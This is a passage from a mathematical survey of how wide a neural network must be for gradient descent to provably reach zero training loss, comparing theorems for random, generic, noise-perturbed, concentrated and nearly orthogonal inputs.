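The argument applies to the $d$ inputs with the most switches, and nobody can say in advance which inputs those will be. Razborov therefore needs a bound that covers every subset at once. For every $k$ and every set $S$ of $k$ inputs, with $X_S$ the matrix of those inputs, random data satisfy

$$\|X_S\|^2\ \lesssim\ 1+\frac kd$$

up to logarithms, with overwhelming probability. The proof fixes one set and shows that it violates the bound with a probability so small that multiplying by the number of sets of that size, which is at most $n^k$, leaves it negligible. The dataset with a shared direction fails this test badly. Any $k$ of its inputs have a squared spectral norm of at least $k/2$, so 1,000 of them already give 500, where random inputs in 1,000 dimensions give a logarithmic factor.

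Razborov now splits the inputs into two groups and controls the Jacobian on each.

- The first group contains the $d$ inputs with the most switches. Its squared spectral norm is of order one, so it is enough that only a small fraction of neurons switch on any one input. The older bound on that fraction, $(n/m)^{1/3}$, is small once $m$ is well above $n$.
- The second group contains all the other inputs. Its squared spectral norm can be of order $n/d$, but the new bound on $s$ applies to each of them. The product $(n/d)\cdot(n/(dm))^{1/3}$ is small once $m$ is well above $(n/d)^4$.

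The resulting width, when only the hidden weights are trained, is

$$m\ \gtrsim\ \max\left(n,\ \frac{n^4}{d^4}\right).$$

The first term is larger when $n<d^{4/3}$. For $d=1{,}000$, both terms equal 10,000 at 10,000 examples. Beyond that point the required width grows steeply, and 100,000 examples need $10^8$ neurons. The theorem is asymptotic and requires the width to exceed these expressions by more than any fixed power of the logarithm of $dm$, so it doesn't give an exact number of neurons for a particular dataset.

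Razborov's theorem also covers networks in which both layers train at once, each with its own step size. With equal step sizes, the required width is the same. If the output weights' step size exceeds the hidden weights' by a factor of more than about $1+n/d$, the term $n^4/d^4$ disappears and a width of order $n$ is enough. For 100,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, a factor somewhat above 100 would reduce the width from $10^8$ to $10^5$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The output weights then account for most of the fit, and training them alone is a convex problem.

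Song and Yang had listed two open problems, which they credit to Yin Tat Lee. The first is whether ReLU networks with width of order $n$ can be guaranteed to train, and the second is whether $md$ of order $n$ is enough, in both cases up to logarithms and data-dependent factors. Razborov's result resolves the first affirmatively for random inputs and $n$ up to $d^{4/3}$, but it does not resolve the second.

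### How much of the gain comes from the assumption

Razborov translated the earlier theorems into a common setting with uniform random inputs. The table below applies that comparison to ReLU networks with only the hidden layer trained, using $n=10{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000$ and ignoring constants and logarithms. It also includes the dataset with a shared direction and the 2022 theorem of Munteanu and colleagues, whose width of $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ does not depend on dispersion.

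| Theorem | Inputs with a shared direction | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (2018) | $n^6=10^{24}$ | $n^6=10^{24}$ |
| Song and Yang (2019) | $n^4=10^{16}$ | $n^4/d^2=10^{10}$ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) | $n^4=10^{16}$ | $n^4/d^3=10^7$ |
| Munteanu and colleagues (2022) | $n^2=10^8$ | $n^2=10^8$ |
| Razborov (2022) | does not apply | $\max(n,\,n^4/d^4)=10^4$ |
| Parameter-count limit | $n/d=10$ | $n/d=10$ |

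These comparisons cover only growth rates, and the full bounds are larger. For example, when $\lambda_0$ is near 0.2, the omitted factor $1/\lambda_0^4$ makes the first three widths for random inputs about 600 times larger.

In the middle column, better proofs reduce the width from $10^{24}$ to $10^8$ without relying on dispersion. However, both columns take $\lambda_0$ to be of order one, which is itself a benefit of these particular inputs.

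Comparing the two columns within a row shows how much dispersion reduces the width a proof requires, and the reduction depends heavily on the proof. Razborov remarks that a closer look at the argument of Du and colleagues would apparently reduce their width for random inputs to $n^6/d$, a reduction by a factor of $d$. The reduction is $d^2$ for Song and Yang and $d^3$ for Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. Razborov's own bound, for $n$ above $d^{4/3}$, is smaller than $n^4$ by a factor of $d^4$. All these proofs make the same assumption about the inputs, but the later ones use it in more places.

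Comparing widths within a row can also exaggerate how much the data matter. In the theorem of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, a shared direction raises the required width by a factor of $10^9$. But the theorem of Munteanu and colleagues requires only $10^8$ neurons for the same inputs, so most of that factor came from the method of proof. If we take the smallest width in each column, the advantage of random inputs shrinks to a factor of $10^4$. Even this may be too high, since none of these theorems shows that a narrower network would fail.

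The advantage also depends on the number of examples, because Razborov's width of $n^4/d^4$ is smaller than $n^2$ only when $n<d^2$. In 1,000 dimensions with more than a million random inputs, the $n^2$ width, which doesn't rely on dispersion, is smaller unless the output weights train fast enough for Razborov's width of order $n$ to apply.

For random inputs with $n\ge d$, every theorem in the table requires at least as many neurons as examples, which is $d$ times the parameter-count limit. (The logarithmic width of Dana and colleagues covers random inputs only when $n$ is at most of order $\sqrt d$.) Razborov's proof requires $m\gtrsim n$ because the weights' movement could all be concentrated on one input. This can happen with arbitrary labels, which can put nearly all of the initial error on a single example. The only clear failures in Razborov's experiments occurred with labels that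 concentrate the error in this way.

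## Generic, perturbed and concentrated inputs: assumptions between the extremes

A network needs roughly one weight per example to fit arbitrary labels, and the ReLU bounds for random inputs require at least $d$ times as many. Networks in practice come much closer to that minimum. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2023) cites random-label experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which about a million weights were enough for 50,000 images and 24 million for 1.2 million images, or about 20 weights per example in both cases.

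Several theorems for generic, slightly perturbed or concentrated inputs bring the required network size close to one weight per example, but they have other drawbacks. For instance, some need an extremely large number of training steps or output weights in the hundreds of millions.

### Why generic inputs are almost never degenerate

A function is analytic if it equals its power series near every point. Polynomials, tanh, softplus and GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not, because of its corner. Theorems about generic inputs usually rely on the fact that the zeros of an analytic function form a set of measure zero, unless the function is zero everywhere.

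To see why, take a point $p$ where the function is not zero. Along any line through $p$, it is an analytic function of one variable that is not identically zero. Near a zero $t_0$ on that line it behaves like $c(t-t_0)^k$ with $c\ne0$, so the zeros on each line are isolated and have total length zero. Integrating over all lines through $p$ shows that the full set of zeros has volume zero.

For fixed weights and an analytic activation, the determinant of the kernel matrix is an analytic function of the $nd$ input coordinates. The determinant is positive exactly when the smallest eigenvalue is positive. Finding a single dataset on which the determinant is nonzero therefore proves that the smallest eigenvalue is positive for generic inputs.

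The inputs in that dataset can be parallel and very close together. For a GELU layer, Wang uses the inputs $t_1e,\dots,t_ne$, where $e$ is a fixed vector and the $t_i$ are different and positive. Expanding the neurons' responses in powers of the $t_i$ shows that the $n$ response vectors are linearly independent when the $t_i$ are small enough. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore positive for this dataset, which implies that it is positive for almost every other dataset too.

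The argument does not bound that eigenvalue away from zero. Two unit vectors at an angle of $10^{-9}$ radians are as generic as two perpendicular ones. With a smooth activation, the smallest eigenvalue for such a pair is of order $10^{-18}$, the square of the angle. With ReLU it is about $1.6\times10^{-10}$, and the width of $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ from Munteanu and colleagues is then more than $10^{20}$ neurons for two examples. Genericity alone therefore gives neither a usable width for the lazy-regime proofs nor a rate of training.

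### A theorem for transformers, with no rate

Wang's theorem avoids this problem because it guarantees only a small gradient. It assumes that the inputs have a joint density and allows the labels to be arbitrary $d$-dimensional vectors, so fitting all $n$ labels means satisfying $nd$ equations.

The general width condition is close to the minimum. One layer must have more than $nd$ weights, and the network's gradients with respect to that layer must be linearly independent for at least one choice of the layer's inputs. Wang verifies this condition for much larger networks, including transformers that normalize the input of every block and have more than $nd$ hidden neurons in the last feedforward block. Their other layers can be narrow. For 10,000 examples and $d=1{,}000$, the last feedforward block needs ten million hidden neurons and has about $2\times10^{10}$ weights, or 2,000 per label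 entry.

Mu and Klabjan call this width "highly unrealistic". It may also be unnecessary, since Wang notes that the bound may not be sharp, and the determinant in the proof involves only $n$ of the neurons. If a width of about $n$ were enough, the block would have about two weights per label entry.

Training also has to avoid weights at which the kernel matrix is singular. These weights form a set $B$ of measure zero. For all but finitely many step sizes (and after a tiny rescaling of the layers, if necessary), the starting points from which one gradient step lands in $B$ also have measure zero. The same is true for any fixed number of steps. A countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, so from almost every starting point, gradient descent never enters $B$.

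Let $\mu_s$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix after $s$ steps, and let $S$ bound how fast the gradient can change near the path of training. As long as the gradient is larger than a chosen tolerance, Wang's bound on the loss is

$$L(W_k)\ \le\ L(W_0)\prod_{s=0}^{k-1}\left(1-\eta\Bigl(1-\frac{\eta S}{2}\Bigr)\frac{2\mu_s}{n}\right).$$

Every factor is below 1, but the product need not approach zero. For example, the product of $1-\frac14$, $1-\frac19$, $1-\frac1{16}$ and so on never falls below $\tfrac12$. Guaranteeing zero loss would require knowing that the $\mu_s$ do not shrink too quickly, which genericity does not ensure.

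Wang's separate theorem about global minima does not fill this gap. Every stationary point outside $B$ has zero loss, but the weights can approach a stationary point in $B$ without ever entering $B$. A set of measure zero can attract almost every path. For example, gradient descent on $w^2$ with a small step size converges to the single point $w=0$ from every starting point.

The theorem has one practical advantage over the lazy-regime results. Under standard initialization and further assumptions about scale, the permitted step size depends on the network's depth and the smaller dimensions of its weight matrices, but not on the largest width. However, the step size may have to shrink to reach a smaller final gradient, because Wang uses a condition on the gradient's direction that holds for every loss with a continuous gradient, but with a constant that can grow in inverse proportion to the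 tolerance.

### Letting an adversary choose, then adding noise

Adding even a little Gaussian noise to the inputs makes any dataset generic with probability one. Smoothed analysis measures how much the amount of noise matters. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is usually fast, even though it is very slow in the worst case.

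An adversary first picks any inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Nature then replaces each one with

$$\bar x_j=x_j+\xi_j,\qquad \xi_j\sim\mathcal N(0,vI),$$

and the algorithm sees only the noisy inputs. The guarantee must hold with high probability for every choice that the adversary can make, and its cost may grow only polynomially in $1/v$. With $v=0$ this is worst-case analysis, and when $v$ is very large the adversary's choice hardly matters. In 100 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate is enough to move two nearly identical inputs about 0.14 apart.

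In *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently*, Ge, Wang and Zhao (2019) use smoothed analysis for networks with polynomial activations. They show that the loss has no bad local minima, rather than requiring the weights to stay near their starting values.

They begin with one hidden layer of $2d+2$ neurons and the activation $z^2$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{2d+2}a_i\,(w_i\cdot x)^2.$$

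Half of the output weights $a_i$ are fixed at $+1$ and half at $-1$. Write $r_j=f(x_j)-y_j$ for the errors, take the loss to be $\frac1{4n}\sum_j r_j^2$, and let

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n r_j\,x_jx_j^{\top}.$$

The $d+1$ neurons with output weight $+1$ have weight vectors in only $d$ dimensions, so these vectors are linearly dependent, and there are numbers $c_i$ with $\sum_i c_i^2=1$ and $\sum_i c_iw_i=0$. If each of these $w_i$ moves by $s\,c_iu$, where $u$ is a unit vector, the terms proportional to $s$ cancel and the prediction on $x_j$ rises by exactly $s^2(u\cdot x_j)^2$. For small $s$, this changes the loss by about $\tfrac12s^2\,u^{\top}Mu$. Doing the same with the other $d+1$ neurons changes it by the opposite amount. Unless $M=0$, at least one of these moves lowers the loss for some $u$.

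So the loss curves downward wherever $M \neq 0$. If the matrices $x_jx_j^{\top}$ are linearly independent, $M=0$ only when every error is zero. The same independence kept $\lambda_0$ away from zero for random inputs, and it is possible for up to $d(d+1)/2$ examples. In 100 dimensions, 202 neurons can fit 5,050 examples, with four weights per example.

Plain gradient descent can still get stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downward in some direction. Ge and colleagues use perturbed gradient descent, which makes a small random change to the weights when the gradient is small. They also add a small penalty on large weights. With these changes, training succeeds even from all-zero weights, where plain gradient descent would never move.

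A quadratic function of the inputs is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels on more than about $d^2/2$ examples. For larger $n$, Ge and colleagues put a fixed layer in front, whose $k=2\lceil\sqrt n\rceil$ neurons compute $(r_i\cdot x)^p$ with random weight vectors $r_i$ and feed the trainable layer. If $n\le d^p$, perturbed gradient descent brings the loss below any chosen positive threshold with high probability. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, one can take $p=2$. The fixed layer then has 200 neurons and the trainable layer has 402, which gives 80,400 trainable weights, about eight per example.

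### Noise buys time instead of width

The size of this network does not depend on the noise variance $v$, but the number of training steps does. Let $\sigma$ measure how far the quadratic products of the fixed layer's outputs are from linear dependence (it is the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists them). Ge and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

$$\sigma\ \ge\ c_p\,\frac{v^p\,\varepsilon^{4p}}{n^{2p+1/2}\,k^{4p}},$$

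where $c_p$ depends only on $p$. Their bound on the number of steps contains a factor $1/\sigma^5$. For a target loss of $\epsilon$, they summarize the number of steps as $(n/v)^{O(p)}/\epsilon^{5/2}$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on $p$.

This is polynomial in $n$ and $1/v$, but the powers are high. With $n=10{,}000$, $p=2$, a failure probability of 0.1 and noise of 0.01 per coordinate, the lower bound on $\sigma$ is about $4\times10^{-53}$, ignoring $c_p$. The factor $1/\sigma^5$ is then around $10^{262}$. Reducing the noise variance by a factor of ten multiplies this factor by $10^{10}$.

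The exponent $4p$ on the failure probability comes from making the measure-zero argument quantitative. By an inequality of Carbery and Wright, which Ge and colleagues cite, a degree-$k$ polynomial of Gaussian variables with mean square 1 has absolute value below $\tau$ with probability at most of order $k\,\tau^{1/k}$. For example, if $g$ is a standard Gaussian, then $|g^k|<\tau$ when $|g|<\tau^{1/k}$, which has probability about $0.8\,\tau^{1/k}$. The proof therefore has to allow for high-degree polynomials being very small with substantial probability.

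Training was much faster in practice than the bound guarantees. Ge and colleagues trained the quadratic network on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, using 3,000 neurons and the optimizer Adam. On the original images, the loss fell to about 0.1 and then decreased more slowly. After they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each pixel, the loss fell below $10^{-5}$. The network could also fit random labels with the noise, but fit them poorly without it.

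The experiment supports the idea that near-dependence among the inputs slows training, but the noise was more than a quarter of each image's length. The images had length 1 and 784 pixels, so the noise vector had a typical length of $0.01\times\sqrt{784}=0.28$. The guarantee also covers only the noisy inputs, so a network that fits them exactly may still not fit the labels at the original inputs.

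### What concentration requires

A distributional assumption can avoid near-dependence without added noise. Under one such assumption, Lipschitz concentration, a function that changes by at most one unit when the input moves by one unit is rarely far from its average, whatever the dimension. For example, the length of a standard Gaussian input in 10,000 dimensions is typically near 100, and it differs from its average by more than 5 with probability below $10^{-5}$.

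Inputs that form two distant clusters do not have the concentration property. For example, suppose each input is the sum of standard Gaussian noise and a centre, which is $+\sqrt d\,e$ or $-\sqrt d\,e$ with equal probability, where $e$ is a unit vector. The function $g(x)=x\cdot e$ has mean zero, but in 10,000 dimensions its value is almost always near $100$ or $-100$. Data with several classes could have the same problem, but whether real datasets are concentrated is an empirical question.

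Bombari and colleagues also list uniform draws from the corners of a cube as an example, but unlike draws from the solid cube, these do not satisfy the condition as stated. Take the corners of $\{-1,1\}^d$ and let $g(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest corner whose coordinates add up to at most zero. In 10,000 dimensions, $g$ is zero for about half of all corners and exceeds 14 for about one in six, and the spread grows as $d^{1/4}$. (The corners do satisfy a weaker version of the condition, limited to convex functions $g$.)

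### Deep networks with about one weight per example

Theorems for concentrated inputs were the first to show that a deep network needs only one layer with order $n$ neurons. Nguyen and colleagues proved that one such layer is enough, up to logarithmic factors, to keep the smallest kernel eigenvalue of a deep ReLU network well above zero at the start of training. The widths of the other layers need only grow as a power of $\log n$. Karhadkar and colleagues point out that the bound holds with high probability only if the input dimension also grows with $\log n$.

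Nguyen and Mondelli (2020) and Nguyen (2021) gave guarantees for training deep networks by gradient descent when one layer has order $n$ neurons. This wide layer is the first layer in the 2020 paper and the last hidden layer in the 2021 paper.

All these proofs analyze the matrix of one layer's outputs on the $n$ examples. For a layer of width $m$, this matrix has $m$ columns, so its rank is at most $m$, and the method fails when $m<n$.

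Bombari and colleagues look instead at the weights between the last two hidden layers. If both layers have width $m$, each example's gradient with respect to these weights is a vector with $m^2$ entries. Each entry is the output of a neuron in the earlier layer multiplied by the influence of a neuron in the later layer on the network's prediction. The gradient vectors of $n$ examples can be linearly independent even when $m$ is only about $\sqrt n$.

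To show that the product vectors are linearly independent, Bombari and colleagues subtract the averages over the data distribution from both factors and from their products. For fixed weights, the resulting vectors are statistically independent and centered, and concentration controls their lengths. Such random vectors are nearly perpendicular when their number is much smaller than their dimension. The smallest eigenvalue falls below the vectors' squared length by at most a fraction of order $(n/m^2)^{1/4}$.

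The theorem covers networks with smooth activations, any fixed number of layers and Gaussian starting weights of the usual size. For these networks, once $m^2$ exceeds $n\log^8n$ by a growing factor, the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix is at least of order $m^2$. If $m$ is comparable to $d$, this bound has the same order as the average eigenvalue. Montanari and Zhong had already proved a similar result for one hidden layer and uniform inputs.

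The proof also requires the widths to grow by at most a constant factor from each layer to the next. Since the first layer receives $d$ inputs, $m$ can be at most of order $d$, so $m^2>n$ requires $d$ to be at least of order $\sqrt n$. A million examples therefore need about 1,000 dimensions, whereas separation bounds work in any fixed dimension of three or more but require greater width.

Bombari and colleagues note that MNIST satisfies $n<d^2$, with $n=60{,}000$ and $d^2\approx615{,}000$, but this comparison leaves out the logarithms in the full condition. For 60,000 examples, $\log^8n$ is about $2\times10^8$, so MNIST would fall far short of that condition. The theorem is asymptotic, however, and the eighth power may well come from the proof technique.

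### From a good kernel matrix to zero loss

The eigenvalue bound applies to the network before training. Bombari and colleagues also prove that gradient descent reaches zero loss at the same network size, for any labels of ordinary size, but this proof requires different starting weights. They pair the neurons of the last hidden layer as Munteanu and colleagues do, so that the network initially outputs zero, and then multiply the variance of the output weights by $d^3n^2$.

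For 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, this gives output weights of typical size $3\times10^8$, so a tiny change in the hidden weights produces a large change in the prediction. With $m=1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, all the weights together need to move only about $10^{-9}$ to fit the data, and the kernel matrix hardly changes over that distance. The theorem therefore reaches nearly one weight per example by putting the network deep in the lazy regime.

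At the largest permitted step size, each step multiplies the loss by about $1-c\,m/(nd)$, where $c$ is a constant. When $m$ is comparable to $d$, cutting the loss by a fixed factor takes on the order of $n$ steps.

In an experiment, four-layer ReLU networks were trained with Adam from ordinary starting weights on Gaussian inputs and labels. The final loss dropped from 1 to 0 as the widths reached order $\sqrt n$. This suggests that the huge output weights are needed for the proof but not for training, at least on data of this kind.

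Current theory requires much wider networks outside the lazy regime. Tsipory and colleagues, who add noise to the training of deep networks, require every hidden layer to have width at least of order $n^2/\lambda_1^2$, up to logarithms, where $\lambda_1$ is the smallest eigenvalue of an infinite-width matrix built from the first layer's outputs. For uniform inputs on a sphere, $\lambda_1$ is of order one when $n$ is polynomial in $d$, so 10,000 examples require about $10^8$ neurons per layer. Even then, the expected loss falls only to a positive floor. Lowering the noise temperature reduces the part of the floor caused by noise, but the required width grows in inverse proportion to the temperature. For networks with one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues prove that the loss reaches zero if the noise is eventually switched off.

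### Random labels on the sphere

*Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (Daniely, 2019) comes within logarithmic factors of the parameter-count limit for networks with one hidden layer and ReLU or most other common activations. It assumes that the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, the labels are independent coin flips of $\pm1$, and $n = d^c$ for a fixed $c > 1$. Stochastic gradient descent can then memorize a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples with a width of order $n/d$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is now the fraction it may miss.

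Memorizing an example here means producing an output with the correct sign. This is easier than matching a real number exactly, because the output only has to satisfy an inequality, not an equation. Training takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Memorizing every example requires $\varepsilon<1/n$, which raises the number of steps to order $n^3$, or $10^{12}$ for 10,000 examples, but doesn't change the bound on the width.

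Daniely also starts with paired neurons and large output weights, so training is almost the same as fitting a linear model on the initial gradients. The proof then needs a function that fits the labels and that this linear model can represent with moderate coefficients. It uses

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)^{q}$$

with a large fixed power $q$. At $x=x_j$, the $j$-th term equals $y_j$ and the others almost vanish. For 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, $q=8$ is enough. A typical inner product of 0.03 raised to the eighth power is about $10^{-12}$, so even thousands of such terms barely change the sum.

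A network with random neurons can approximate $g$ at the training inputs with error of order $\sqrt{n/(dm)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This error is small when $m$ is much larger than $n/d$. The factor of $d$ appears because each neuron has $d$ weights, which for well-dispersed inputs are about as useful as $d$ separate random features.

Daniely measures dispersion by the smallest $R$ for which the mean of $(x\cdot u)^2$ is at most $R^2/d$ in every direction $u$. For a fixed dataset, $R^2=d\,\|X\|^2/n$, which is near 1 for random inputs when $n$ is much larger than $d$. In a more general theorem from the same paper, the width is proportional to $R^2$. For the random dataset with a shared direction, $R^2$ is about $d/2$, so the width for a fixed $\varepsilon$ rises from order $n/d$ to order $n$.

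Daniely's bound is much smaller than Razborov's width of at least order $n$, partly because Daniely's labels are random, while Razborov's result allows labels that put nearly all of the error on one example. The logarithmic factors in Daniely's bound are also large. For 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, $n/d$ is 10, but with $q=8$ the proof multiplies it by $\log^{10}d$, which is more than $10^8$.

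The follow-up paper *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks* (Daniely, 2020) replaces the unusual starting weights with a standard orthogonal initialization. It shows that a single large gradient step then lets $m$ neurons memorize on the order of $md/\log^4d$ Gaussian inputs with random labels. The result holds for a large family of activations, but the paper leaves the ReLU case open. In 1,000 dimensions, $\log^4d$ is about 2,300, so ignoring constants, 1,000 neurons with a million weights memorize about 440 examples, few enough for a single linear function to separate.

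## Nearly orthogonal inputs: convergence with logarithmic width

With one exception, every zero-loss theorem above needs a width that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. The exception is the 2025 theorem of Dana and colleagues, which needs only

$$m\ \ge\ 4\log\frac n\varepsilon$$

neurons, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of failure over the starting weights. For 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 56 neurons. The inputs have to be very close to orthogonal, however. Random inputs would need about $10^8$ dimensions for 10,000 of them to qualify.

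### Two conditions, one on the data and one on the start

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and gradient flow trains both layers. Dana and colleagues divide the output by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ and run the flow $m$ times faster to compensate. They average the loss over the examples, so that $L=\frac1{2n}\sum_i r_i^2$, where $r_i=y_i-f(x_i)$ is the error on example $i$.

The condition on the data is the low-correlation condition from the first section, $\|E\|<\min_i|y_i|\,/\,(\sqrt n\,\max_i|y_i|)$ for inputs of length 1, where $E$ is the matrix of inner products between different inputs.

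At initialization, each neuron's output weight $a_j$ must be larger in absolute value than the norm of its hidden weight vector $w_j$. Multiplying $w_j$ by a positive number and dividing $a_j$ by the same number leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged, and because of this symmetry, gradient flow keeps $a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$ constant. Since this difference starts positive, $a_j$ can never reach zero or change sign.

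For every dataset that meets the first condition, the loss converges to zero with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is a worst-case guarantee, since only the starting weights are random. The loss eventually shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least order $1/n$. The factor $1/n$ appears because the loss is averaged, and with the summed loss of the earlier sections the rate is of at least constant order.

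### One active neuron per example

The proof follows a single quantity along the path that training takes:

$$\mu(t)=\frac{m\,\|\nabla L\|^2}{L}=-\frac1L\,\frac{dL}{dt},\qquad\text{so}\qquad L(t)=L(0)\,e^{-\int_0^t\mu(s)\,ds}.$$

If $\mu$ stays above a positive constant, the loss converges to zero. This inequality has to hold only on the path, which may lead far from the starting weights, whereas the similar inequality of Allen-Zhu and colleagues holds only near them.

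To bound $\mu$ from below, look at the gradient for one neuron's hidden weights. It is proportional to $a_j\sum r_ix_i$, summed over the examples on which the neuron is active. If the inputs were strongly correlated, the terms in this sum could cancel. With low correlation they cannot, because the squared length of the sum is at least $(1-\|E\|)\sum r_i^2$. Adding up over all neurons gives

$$\mu(t)\ \ge\ \frac{2\,(1-\|E\|)}{n}\ \min_i\ \frac1m\sum_{j\text{ active on }x_i}a_j^2 .$$

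For two or more examples, the low-correlation condition keeps $1-\|E\|$ above 0.29, and the starting condition keeps every $a_j^2$ away from zero. So $\mu$ can approach zero only if some example loses all its active neurons.

Suppose that $y_i$ is positive, and take the neuron with a positive output weight that responds most strongly to $x_i$. While it is active, its response changes at the rate

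$$\frac{d}{dt}(w_j\cdot x_i)=\frac{a_j}{n}\Bigl[\,r_i+\sum_{k\ne i,\ \text{active}}(x_i\cdot x_k)\,r_k\Bigr].$$

The sum is interference from the other examples. Its absolute value is at most $\|E\|$ times the length of the error vector, and that length never grows during training. If the network's predictions start near zero, the length is at most about $\sqrt n\max_i|y_i|$, and the low-correlation condition makes the interference smaller in magnitude than $y_i$.

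If the response falls towards zero, so do all the positive contributions to $f(x_i)$, because this neuron has the strongest response of those with positive output weights. The prediction is then zero or negative, so $r_i\ge y_i$. The error on $x_i$ outweighs the interference, which makes the bracket positive, so the response rises and can never reach zero. There is always a neuron with the strongest response, although which neuron it is may change during training.

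Dana and colleagues state their theorem for starting weights of any scale, but their argument as written requires the initial squared error to be at most $n\max_iy_i^2$. This fails if the starting predictions are much larger than the labels. The theorem would then need a stricter limit on $\|E\|$, unless the inputs are exactly orthogonal and so do not interfere.

The last step is to bound the probability that some example starts without a suitable neuron. A random neuron's output weight has the right sign with probability $\tfrac12$, and the neuron is active on $x_i$ with probability $\tfrac12$, so it is suitable for $x_i$ with probability $\tfrac14$. All $m$ neurons are unsuitable for a given example with probability $(3/4)^m$, so the probability that some example has no suitable neuron is at most $n(3/4)^m$. This is below $\varepsilon$ once $m$ is at least $3.48\log(n/\varepsilon)$, which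 Dana and colleagues round up to $4\log(n/\varepsilon)$. Without the rounding, 49 neurons would be enough for 10,000 examples.

Logarithmic width is unavoidable for orthogonal inputs because a neuron that is inactive on an example stays inactive on it for the rest of training. Consider a network with 20 neurons, ten with positive and ten with negative output weights, trained on 10,000 examples. For each example, ten neurons have output weights that match the sign of its label, and all ten start inactive on it with probability $1/1024$. About ten examples therefore start with no active neuron of the matching sign, and training never fits them.

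The width needs to grow logarithmically only because the starting weights are random. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove convergence to zero loss with two neurons, one of each sign, for random inputs in very high dimension. They choose starting weights that make both neurons active on every example, and they train only the hidden weights. Their proof covers gradient descent with finite steps, whereas Dana and colleagues treat only gradient flow.

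### Training outside the lazy regime

This argument does not limit how far the weights move. Lazy-regime proofs need a width polynomial in $n$ to keep the whole kernel matrix close to its initial value. Here the neurons may change direction, grow, and become inactive on most examples, as long as each example keeps at least one active neuron of the right sign.

The weights can move far. Suppose 10,000 orthonormal inputs have labels $\pm1$, half of each sign. In a network whose output is the plain sum over neurons, any weights that fit these labels have a total squared length of at least $2(\sqrt{5000}+\sqrt{5000})\approx283$. If the weights start near zero, they have to move a distance of about 17, which is many times their starting length.

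Orthogonal inputs allow a much fuller description of the training trajectory. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves that training from small weights reaches zero loss and, as the initialization scale shrinks to zero, finds the interpolating weights with the smallest Euclidean norm. The proof assumes that some neuron with a positive output weight is active on every positively labeled example, and that some neuron with a negative output weight is active on every negatively labeled one. A random neuron satisfies the positive condition for 50 examples with probability $2^{-51}$, so a dataset of 100 examples, half of them positive, would require around $10^{15}$ neurons.

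Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, describe what happens at logarithmic width. In the limit of very small starting weights, the loss stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly each time a new neuron grows. While a neuron is tiny, its length grows exponentially at the rate

$$\frac1n\sqrt{\textstyle\sum y_i^2},$$

where the sum covers the unfitted examples on which the neuron is active and has the right sign. The first neuron to reach ordinary size fits all of those examples and then stops changing. The remaining neurons turn towards the examples that are left. Each new neuron is active on about half of the remaining examples of its sign, so the number of unfitted examples roughly halves each time, and about $\log n$ neurons fit nearly all of them. In a run with six neurons and 64 orthonormal inputs, the drops came at the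 times that Town and colleagues had calculated from the starting weights alone.

They also show that the final weights are nearly as small as possible. When the labels have equal size, the total squared length of the weights is, with high probability, at most five times the minimum.

This growth also speeds up training. In the same plain-sum network, a neuron that fits $k$ labels of $\pm1$ on its own needs $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|=\sqrt k$. The two factors are nearly equal once they are large, so $a_j^2\approx\sqrt k$. If $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the bound on $\mu$ rises from order $1/n$ to order $1/\sqrt n$. Dana and colleagues prove that, for a fixed width, the rate on orthogonal inputs never exceeds this order, and they conjecture that training usually attains it. They trained 500 networks on 1,000 to 2,000 orthogonal inputs in 2,000 dimensions, and the final rates closely fit a $1/\sqrt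 n$ law.

### What goes wrong when output weights start small

Orthogonal inputs alone do not guarantee success. Dana and colleagues give an example with two neurons and two orthogonal inputs, where the first label is large and positive and the second is negative and somewhat smaller in magnitude. Both neurons start active on both inputs, but their output weights are tiny.

The larger label dominates the gradient, so both output weights become positive, even if one started negative. The network then gives a positive output on the second input, whose label is negative. Gradient flow lowers both neurons' responses to that input until they reach zero. No neuron is then active on it, so its gradient vanishes and its error stays at the full size of the label.

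The starting condition rules this out by fixing the sign of every output weight. It may be stronger than necessary, and Dana and colleagues note that the default initialization in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is very unlikely to satisfy it. In their experiments, they drew the hidden weights first and then made each output weight larger.

### Early alignment

With correlated inputs, small starting weights can cause a different failure. While all the weights are tiny, the predictions are close to zero and the errors are close to the labels. A neuron with a positive output weight then turns towards

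$$D(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\ w\cdot x_i>0}y_i\,x_i,$$

and a neuron with a negative output weight turns away from it. The speed of turning does not depend on how small the weights are. Growing to ordinary size takes longer the smaller they start, in proportion to the logarithm of one over the starting scale. From a small enough start, most neurons have therefore settled into a few directions before any of them affects the output. This is early alignment, which Maennel and colleagues first described in 2018.

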